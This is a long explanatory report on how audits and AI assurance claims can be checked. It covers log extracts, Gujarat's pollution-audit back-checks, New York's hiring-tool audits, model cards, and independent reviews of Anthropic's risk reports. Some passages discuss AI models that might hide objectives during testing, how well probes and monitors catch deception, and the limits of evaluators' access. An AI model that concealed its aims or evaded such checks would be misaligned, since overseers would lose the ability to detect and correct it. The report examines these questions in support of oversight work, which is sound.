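Suppose a log has ten entries, with evidence of misconduct in entry 9, and a company gives an auditor only entries 3 to 7. All five signatures are valid and the hashes link up, so checking those entries more carefully won't reveal the omission. The auditor needs to know which period the extract covers and, from another source, how many entries the log contained at the end of that period. The same applies if the company cuts off the end of the log and presents entry 7 as the latest.

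*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a mistake of this kind in its authors' own product, which approves and records the actions of AI agents. When the product exports records, it states whether they are complete. Oswal and Cadeddu explain that it must answer "false" if it can't determine this, and that they originally got this wrong and had to fix it. Defaulting to "true" is a way of failing open. They work for the company that makes the product and do not report how well it performs for customers, but their admission shows how easily the error can occur in a system designed to produce evidence.

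Their product signs each customer's log with a key its operator controls. An operator with access to both the database and the key could rewrite the whole log and sign it again, and the new version would pass every check. Someone with an earlier copy could expose the change by comparing the two. A regulator that collects a copy, or just the latest hash, every month would therefore make it much harder to rewrite earlier entries undetected, without having to read everything it collects.

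Even that would not help with events that were never logged. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that an agent that never asks their system for permission leaves no record there, and such agents most need watching. Fina's certificates could also have stayed out of the public logs. To find missing entries, a verifier has to compare the log with a record someone else keeps, such as a bank's list of payments or a website's list of submitted forms. The police department's tip records could have served this purpose if anyone had known to compare them with Anthropic's.

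A complete log may still name the wrong actor. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give AI agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. Others let agents use a person's login. When an agent sends an email with an employee's login, a genuine log entry names the employee as the sender, and a reviewer would need another record to find out that the employee did not send it.

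## Field experiments and compliance counts on audit reports

A good way to test an auditor's report or a log is to compare it with a record someone else made. Such records are rare because few people pay for the same measurement twice. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers had a second team repeat some pollution auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report how this and other changes affected the auditors and the factories they audited.

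### Pollution audits that nobody trusted

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler's exhaust, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The rules were strict on paper, since the regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their certification and close factories that failed to submit a report.

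The prices suggested that many auditors were not taking the measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and factory managers said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000.

The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use, so its review of them was "mostly pro forma". Factory owners went to court and lost when they tried to have the audits abolished on the grounds that the regulator did not follow up on them. Auditors had little reason to measure carefully because the regulator ignored their results, and it ignored them partly because the numbers were often invented.

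### What the trial changed

The study covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
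3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same places and with the same methods. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

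Auditors knew that the colleges would repeat 20% of readings, but not which ones. An auditor who invented one reading had an 80% chance of avoiding a back-check. If each reading was selected independently, an auditor who invented ten had only about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of avoiding a back-check on all of them.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at factories under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. That gave the researchers a second reading for both groups.

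### False reports

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. The back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously clean result. Some factories were much cleaner than reported, perhaps because writing down a standard figure took less work than documenting a very low one.

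| Finding | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between the compliance rates in audits and back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, though auditors still placed too many readings just under the limit.

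Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in 2010 worked under both systems at once. A comparison within firms found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory under the new system. The change in reporting therefore did not come from more honest people taking over the work. These firms were evidently able to measure pollution, and did so when the arrangement rewarded it.

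### Pollution from the factories

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution again in both groups. Pollution under the new system was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower, a unit based on how much readings vary between factories. The 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The difference is partly due to several extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

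The improvement was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the factories that polluted the most. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

How the regulator punished polluters probably explains this pattern, because a truthful audit was a serious threat to the dirtiest factories but only a minor nuisance to the rest. When its inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the regulator issued a closure warning or cut off the factory's electricity in more than 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

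Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced a benefit of $7,300. The benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does, and the cleanup cost includes only equipment.

### Why the four parts cannot be separated

Each factory received the whole package or none of it, so the trial can't show how much any one part contributed. The sample of 473 factories was too small to test the parts individually. Some parts would probably not have worked alone. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If auditors were paid more without back-checks, they could keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to the factory, and go on inventing numbers.

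Weaker evidence suggests that accuracy-based pay and back-checks each made reports more accurate. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so another change at the same moment could have caused the rise. They also found signs that auditors reported more accurately at factories under the old system after a recent back-check, apparently because they realised they could be back-checked there too.

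The trial lasted two years. Over a longer period, auditors might learn to collude with the people who check them.

### New York's audits of hiring software

Under New York City's audit requirement for AI, as in Gujarat's old system, the company that needs the audit hires the auditor. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race. They must also publish a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates about the software.

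The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

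Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the required documents (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, and an outsider can't see how either makes its decisions. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

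Later counts also found few audits. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) cites a public tracker that listed 25 companies with posted reports, two of which had since taken theirs down. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months searching for audits and found them for about 2% of the Fortune 500.

### What the published audits contain

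Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports, covering 116 audits. The city keeps no public collection of the reports, and the law does not set a format, so the researchers had to extract numbers from documents, slides and web pages. Employers and auditors often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared from its website before the researchers had saved a proper copy.

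Missing data can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. It also rejects another 40 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 40 were women, the tool advanced 45 of 140 women, or 32%, and the ratio was 0.64. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for applicants whose sex or race was unknown, they found that many of the audited tools could have ratios below 0.8.

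Some audits relied on test data, and others combined data in ways that readers could not follow. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the law does not specify how auditors should get access to a tool, which evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. It is also unclear whether they should test the software alone or the whole hiring decision. Two careful auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool.

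Nearly all the ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. The tools may be fair by that measure, but employers with worse results also had a reason not to publish them. Fines under Local Law 144 run up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 for a year if the city counts only one violation per day. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit could help the plaintiffs.

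### The Comptroller checks the city's checks

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the review's methods and findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI, sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

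The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the department's work by examining the same companies, and found at least 17 potential violations concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. One company could account for several of these, and nobody had confirmed them, so the count doesn't show that 17 companies broke the law. But differences of judgement alone can't easily explain the gap between one and 17.

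According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department decided whether companies had violated the law without using its formal workbook for such reviews or consulting the city's technology office, though it could have done both. Its staff therefore opened the audits without carrying out the checks the city had designed.

The choice of companies limited the review further. The department took the 32 names from lists compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Every company on those lists had already published an audit, so the sample excluded employers that used a hiring tool without publishing one.

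The department relied on complaints to find such employers. To test the complaint process, the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with invented complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. In one case, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. A department spokesperson had told Columbia News Service in 2024 that the city had received no complaints about the law. That was poor evidence of compliance, both because of the failures found in the test calls and because many applicants have no way of knowing that software rejected them.

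### The city's response

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it promised to track complaints, train its staff, consult the technology office and monitor whether companies renew their audits each year. It also agreed to use interviews and software demonstrations as well as documents.

The department declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also declined to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it said it might look at selected cases. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But a regulator that relies on complaints, and whose helpline loses most of them, would see little evidence even if many employers were breaking the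 law.

Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it may do so but rarely does. Either way, the department needs no special power to read audits that companies have already put online.

The department has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Most of the recent initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, so the new staff will have to divide their time between those areas and hiring audits.

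### Three failures that look alike

An employer may never have commissioned an audit, may have commissioned one and kept it private, or may have published one that nobody examined. Each failure needs a different check to expose it.

| Failure | What an outsider sees | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | Nothing | A regulator asking employers which tools they use and how |
| Audit not published | Nothing | A register of audits, or auditors' lists of clients |
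| Audit published but not examined | A report | Repeating the calculations, or asking the regulator for its review |

A search of websites, like the one by Wright and colleagues, can't show whether an employer with no posted audit never had one done, kept it private, or doesn't use such software. Fines for missing reports might also move employers from the first row of the table to the last, which would improve the compliance figures without anyone learning more about the tools.

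Gujarat's regulator could more easily notice missing reports because it knew which factories existed and roughly what they produced. Still, under either system, about 30% of the factories in the study submitted no audit in a given year. Some disputed that the rule applied to them, as New York's employers can, and others had closed or risked the penalty. The reform made the submitted reports more truthful but did not increase their number. There were also signs that, under the old system, especially dirty factories were less likely to submit a report, so even a perfect check of the reports would have missed some of the worst polluters.

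### When a few readers are enough

Companies listed on American stock exchanges file their annual reports in EDGAR, a free public database run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Loughran and McDonald's *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (2017) used the database's server records to count requests from 2003 to 2012. Investors requested the average company's annual report only about 28 times immediately after it appeared. A request shows at most that somebody opened the report. Investors could also have obtained it elsewhere, and a report with few readers may still influence many people.

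Yet 28 readers can be enough to move a share price. Suppose an analyst at a fund with $50 million in a company's shares finds a problem in the report that will lower the share price by 2%. Selling early saves the fund $1 million, which pays for a lot of reading. Those sales push the price down, so later buyers pay less even if they never opened the report. Somebody with $5,000 in the shares would save only $100 and can reasonably leave the reading to others.

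Bias audits have no equivalent of the share price, so a job applicant who finds a flaw in one and decides not to apply does nothing to protect the next applicant. Unlike the analyst, readers of these audits also earn nothing from finding a fault. The people who did read them closely were researchers and public auditors at Cornell, the ACLU and the Comptroller's office. Their work did not depend on profiting from the result, and none of them could impose a fine under the law.

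### What carries over to audits of AI systems

Most outside audits of algorithms are paid for as Gujarat's old audits were, by the company being audited. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. An organisation that reviews itself gets 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, a separate firm paid by the audited company gets 2, and an auditor appointed and paid by someone else, with enforceable rights of access, gets 3. The paper places most third-party algorithmic audits at 2. Gujarat's reform moved its auditors roughly from 2 to 3 but added back-checks at the same time, so the trial doesn't show that changing who pays would be enough.

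Back-checks are harder to arrange for AI than for pollution. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later with the same instrument, but a company may have updated its model since the audit, and the auditor's test data may be confidential. The checker therefore needs access to the version the auditor tested. For a hiring tool, the checker could recalculate the impact ratios from the employer's own applicant records, which would also show how many applicants the auditor left out.

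The second checker must also be likely to notice what the first one missed. Gujarat used engineering colleges that were not allowed to audit the factories in the study, so they had no business there to protect. AI companies and auditors increasingly use AI agents to do the checking, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that two agents built on the same model may share blind spots. If two checkers each miss a fraction *p* of faults, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, both miss a fault with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.2, two checkers let through 4% of faults if their misses are uncorrelated and 18.4% if the correlation is 0.9, compared with 20% for one checker alone. A human checker doesn't share the model's components, but both may still miss a fault that is hard to find.

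Paying auditors for accuracy requires a result that someone can measure again. Gujarat's auditors earned more when their numbers matched the back-checks, and the same incentive could be used for an impact ratio or a score on a fixed test. It would be much harder to use for a judgement, such as whether a company's safety procedures are adequate, because two honest experts may disagree and a bonus for matching would encourage them to copy each other.

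The regulator's response also matters. In Gujarat, truthful reports were followed by cleaner water mainly where the regulator was known to punish severe pollution. Local Law 144 sets no penalty for a bad result. An employer could publish an accurate audit showing that its software selects women at half the rate of men, notify its candidates, and comply fully with the law. Any penalty would have to come under a different law, usually after someone complained to a different agency.

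## Model cards, system cards and risk reports from AI developers

AI developers mostly describe their own models, and they decide what to test and how much of the results to publish. New York's employers, by contrast, must at least have someone else test their hiring software.

AI developers took the basic format of these documents from *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. It proposed that every trained model come with one or two pages on what the model was for, how its developers had tested it, and how well it worked for different groups of people. One sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, listed error rates by age and gender, so a buyer could see whether the program worked worse for some groups.

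Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for many relying parties. A programmer could use a card to choose between models, a company to decide whether to adopt one, and a policymaker to see how a model might fail. Someone harmed by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. Mitchell and colleagues did not name a verifier, though they acknowledged that a card is only as reliable as its author. They saw outside audits as a separate tool.

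The documents have since become much longer. System cards for the largest models are often more than a hundred pages long, and some developers also publish risk reports, in which they argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has 186 pages. At three minutes a page, reading it would take more than nine hours, not counting time spent checking its claims.

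### What studies of model cards count

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Nearly three quarters of the cards had something in the section on training, but fewer than a fifth described the model's limitations or gave evaluation results, and only about 2% covered its environmental impact. Hugging Face has grown enormously since then, so these figures are out of date. They still show a problem that comes before verification, which is that most cards gave outsiders no evaluation results to re-test.

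The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and weekly downloads of those models then tended to rise moderately. Users apparently value documentation, perhaps because it includes instructions for running the model. The rise doesn't show that anyone tested the claims in the cards.

The best-known measure of disclosure by the largest developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100. In the December 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers had changed the questions and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they had used, and what happened once people were using their models.

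Both studies measure completeness, so a company can earn credit for stating how much computing power it used whether or not anyone outside could confirm the number. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose AI "nutrition labels" in a fixed format that software could read, with required fields for bias, energy use and the origin of the training data. Software could then easily reject a label with no fairness measure for subgroups, which would be a real check, but it would also accept an invented measure.

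Nobody seems to have measured how many buyers or regulators read system cards, or how often anyone repeats the tests in them. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues studied how analysts used cards supplied to them, so the study can't show who would look for one unprompted. Counting page visits would not help much, because Hugging Face displays the card on the model's main page, where people also go to download the files.

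Outsiders also run their own tests on the models. For its March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2026) could draw on its own measurements of the length of software tasks that several Claude models can complete. Such tests provide separate evidence of a model's abilities, but they generally use different tasks from the developer's, so they neither confirm nor refute a particular score in a system card.

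### Four ways to check a developer's claim

Readers can check some claims from the document alone. They can see whether the totals add up, whether the report states which version was tested, and whether the conclusion follows from the evidence given. This takes time and expertise but no cooperation from the company.

Checking other claims requires access to the model. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 80% of 500 test questions correctly. If the true rate is 80%, an outsider who tests the model on 500 new, similar questions has a 95% chance of getting a score between about 76.5% and 83.5%. A score of 78% would be unremarkable, but 70% would need explaining. The developer may still have reported its score accurately, because results also depend on the instructions, the tools the model can use and how long it may work on each question. If the developer doesn't publish those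 settings, the outsider can't tell whether the reported score is false or the test conditions were different.

Querying a model works better for showing that it can do something than for showing that it never will. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 conversations, a tester who holds 3,000 conversations has a 74% chance of seeing none. The tester would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way during tests as in ordinary use.

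Checking claims about a company's own conduct requires access to the company. To find out whether it monitors its AI agents, an evaluator has to see the monitoring system, and preferably have an agent misbehave on purpose to test whether the system detects it. A few claims can't be checked even with that access, because nobody has a method for checking them.

### One risk report, claim by claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a useful test of this sorting because it numbers its claims. The part on misalignment, which means an AI model acting on aims its developer did not intend, has eight main claims. The table sorts some of them, and other parts of the report, by the access an outsider would need to check them.

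| What the outsider needs | Examples from the report | What a check could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The document | The argument from the eight claims to an overall level of risk | Find gaps, contradictions or steps that don't follow |
| The model | Claim 1: the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skill to do harm without being caught | Find a counterexample, but not prove that none exists |
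| The company's systems and records | Claim 3.3, about the processes used in training; the appendix on monitoring, isolated test environments and protection of the model's files | Inspect the systems, compare them with the description, and plant faults |
| A method nobody has yet | Claim 3: severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has discovered, is very unlikely; Claim 7: the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong | Gather evidence for or against, without settling the matter |

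The rows overlap. Anthropic supports Claim 3 partly with its experience of earlier models and partly with its own tests, and an evaluator with access could examine both. Even if both held up, the evaluator would still have to judge the likelihood that everyone had missed something.

A claim about an unreleased model also moves down the table, because outsiders can't query the model. The August report covers both released and internal models, and for the internal ones an ordinary researcher can only read what Anthropic wrote. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so is hardly an outside verifier.

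Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several unflattering disclosures, including a case in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources and nobody was monitoring them. Such admissions are more credible than self-praise, since a company has little reason to invent them. But a reader can't tell whether the company left out other incidents. An extract from a log has the same problem, and in both cases the reader would need a record from another source to check.

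### The gap between claims and access

Seth and Sankarapu, of the company Lexsi Labs, argue that AI rules now depend on claims that outsiders lack the access to verify. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call this the "audit gap". They use a scale of access with five levels:

1. asking the model questions and observing its answers
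2. reading documents about it
3. limited access to its internal workings
4. full access to its weights, training data and training process
5. access under a state's legal powers

For each of 21 laws, codes and policies, the researchers compare *A*, the level of access that the accepted evidence depends on, with *V*, the level that independent verifiers can usually get. A rule is rated green if *V* is at least as high as *A*, amber if *V* is lower but a special access arrangement could close the gap, and red if the necessary access isn't available at scale.

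Seth and Sankarapu's rating of California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, shows a flaw in their method. They record that the evidence the law accepts requires only questions and documents. The evaluators they list can already ask questions, and some also receive documents, so by their own rule SB 53 should be green or close to it, but they rate it red. They give the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models the same access code but rate those amber.

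Their explanation for the red rating is that questions and documents can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives. This concerns the access needed to prove a claim, but *A* was supposed to measure the access assumed by the evidence a law accepts. For SB 53, these levels differ. Verifiers can get the kind of evidence the law accepts, but it may be too weak to support what people conclude from it. The argument still holds in this form, but the problem is then more with the evidence than with the verifiers' access. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to declare that its model has no hidden objectives. It requires a summary of the developer's risk assessment, in which the developer could honestly say that the question is open.

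Seth and Sankarapu's central argument is that a model hiding an objective during tests can produce the same answers as a model without one, so passing the tests doesn't distinguish between them. How much this matters depends on how well the model hides its objective. Suppose an evaluator initially puts the chance of a hidden objective at 5%. If a model with one would always pass, a pass leaves the estimate at 5%. If the tests had a 40% chance of exposing the objective, a pass would lower the estimate to about 3%. Behavioural tests can therefore provide some evidence that a hidden objective is absent, but nobody knows how likely they are to expose one.

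Access to a model's internals can provide more evidence. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments with linear probes, simple programs that look for a pattern in a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, about 91% of the flags would be false alarms. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are immature and could themselves create false confidence. They suggest trying them under voluntary agreements, and say that if the results can't be reproduced, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

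The paper dates from May 2026 and takes its values of *V* from access agreements made in 2024 and 2025. Some evaluators have since gained much deeper access.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has examined several of Anthropic's claims about risk, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions for that review. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

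In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. An updated review had appeared by May, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it anticipated. The review was therefore followed by plans to change the report.

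Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on misalignment more quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* is, in their words, "relatively lightweight" and draws only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

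If the risk is low mainly because the model's abilities are limited, the risk could grow with each more capable model, and the reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the increase. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. The greater limitation is that they had only Anthropic's account. They could check whether its reasoning was coherent and compare the private version with the public one, but they could not inspect the monitoring system.

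### A factor of slightly less than two

METR received more information for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review, published in November, drew on the private version of the August report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

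The dispute was over a small difference in wording. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report described a large AI-driven speed-up in its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

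The public sentence may have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about which side it fell on. Only someone with both versions of the report could have seen this omission. Reading the public version more carefully or questioning Claude would not have revealed it.

Readers of METR's own work faced a similar difficulty. Alongside the review, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions existed, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

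Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than not knowing that anything was left out. But they still have to trust METR's judgement, which is hard to check. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion, but finding out would require a second evaluation.

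### Evaluators inside the companies

In early 2026, METR ran a month-long pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that they held back nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes.

Anthropic's arrangement became more permanent in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR and compares the role to that of examiners who work inside banks. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it will show the evidence to evaluators and let them report their conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise and must be independent, which rules out owning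 shares in the company they evaluate.

The six METR team members use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish, unlike in the October review. It can still require narrow redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, but evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

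OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. With four assessors, a problem is less likely to go unnoticed if their scopes overlap, but if each examines a different part of the company, every part still has only one checker.

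*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because the two organisations have close ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as having a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

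METR's findings since then count somewhat against the worry about independence. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have called its reasoning far from adequate or said it might have crossed a warning threshold. But social ties can also influence what evaluators choose to examine, and readers can't tell from published criticism what they chose not to examine.

Anthropic's search for break-ins covered about 481 million transcripts, far more than METR's staff could read. If all six METR employees did nothing but read, at one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year, they would get through 720,000 in a year, or 0.15%. That sample would be ample for estimating how often a common problem occurs, but it would almost certainly miss four break-ins. For rare events, the team therefore has to rely on automated searches and on knowing where to look. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's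 policy chief, says in EconoTimes that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

Access can help even before an evaluator reads anything, as it did when gathering transcripts for METR led Anthropic to the fourth break-in.

Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic says companies pledged in a White House accord on advanced AI to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge lets a company choose its evaluator and negotiate the terms, whereas a bank can't replace its government examiners if it dislikes their findings.

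### What California and the EU require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most powerful models.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
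|---|---|---|
| What the developer must publish | A framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each new model, with a summary of its risk assessment | Summaries of its safety framework and model reports, if they are needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| What it must send to the authorities | Summaries of its assessments of risk from using models internally, and reports of critical safety incidents | The full framework and model reports |
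| Independent evaluation | It must state how far third parties were involved, but doesn't have to involve any | Normally required, with exceptions such as for models similar to ones already shown to be safe |
| Who can enforce the rules | California's attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office, under the AI Act |

Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. Seth and Sankarapu are therefore wrong to write that California removed civil penalties when it replaced an earlier, vetoed bill with SB 53. But the law doesn't assign anyone to test the published reports routinely. A false statement can lead to a penalty only if somebody discovers it, and the evidence may be inside the company.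 SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, which could help bring such evidence out. It also lets companies redact trade secrets, but they must justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two.

Penalising companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy that contains nothing binding about how it uses models internally. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this as necessary for flexibility. A verifier checking compliance with SB 53 would measure the company against the document it wrote for that purpose, so a company could pass by following one that promises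 little.

The EU's approach gives the verifier more information and power. The AI Office receives the full reports, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand further information, evaluate models itself and impose fines. But it can choose when to use these powers, and the AI Act doesn't require it to repeat the tests in every report. The public sees at most a summary, so outsiders are even less able to check the full reports than a published system card.

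## Ways to get AI assurance evidence checked

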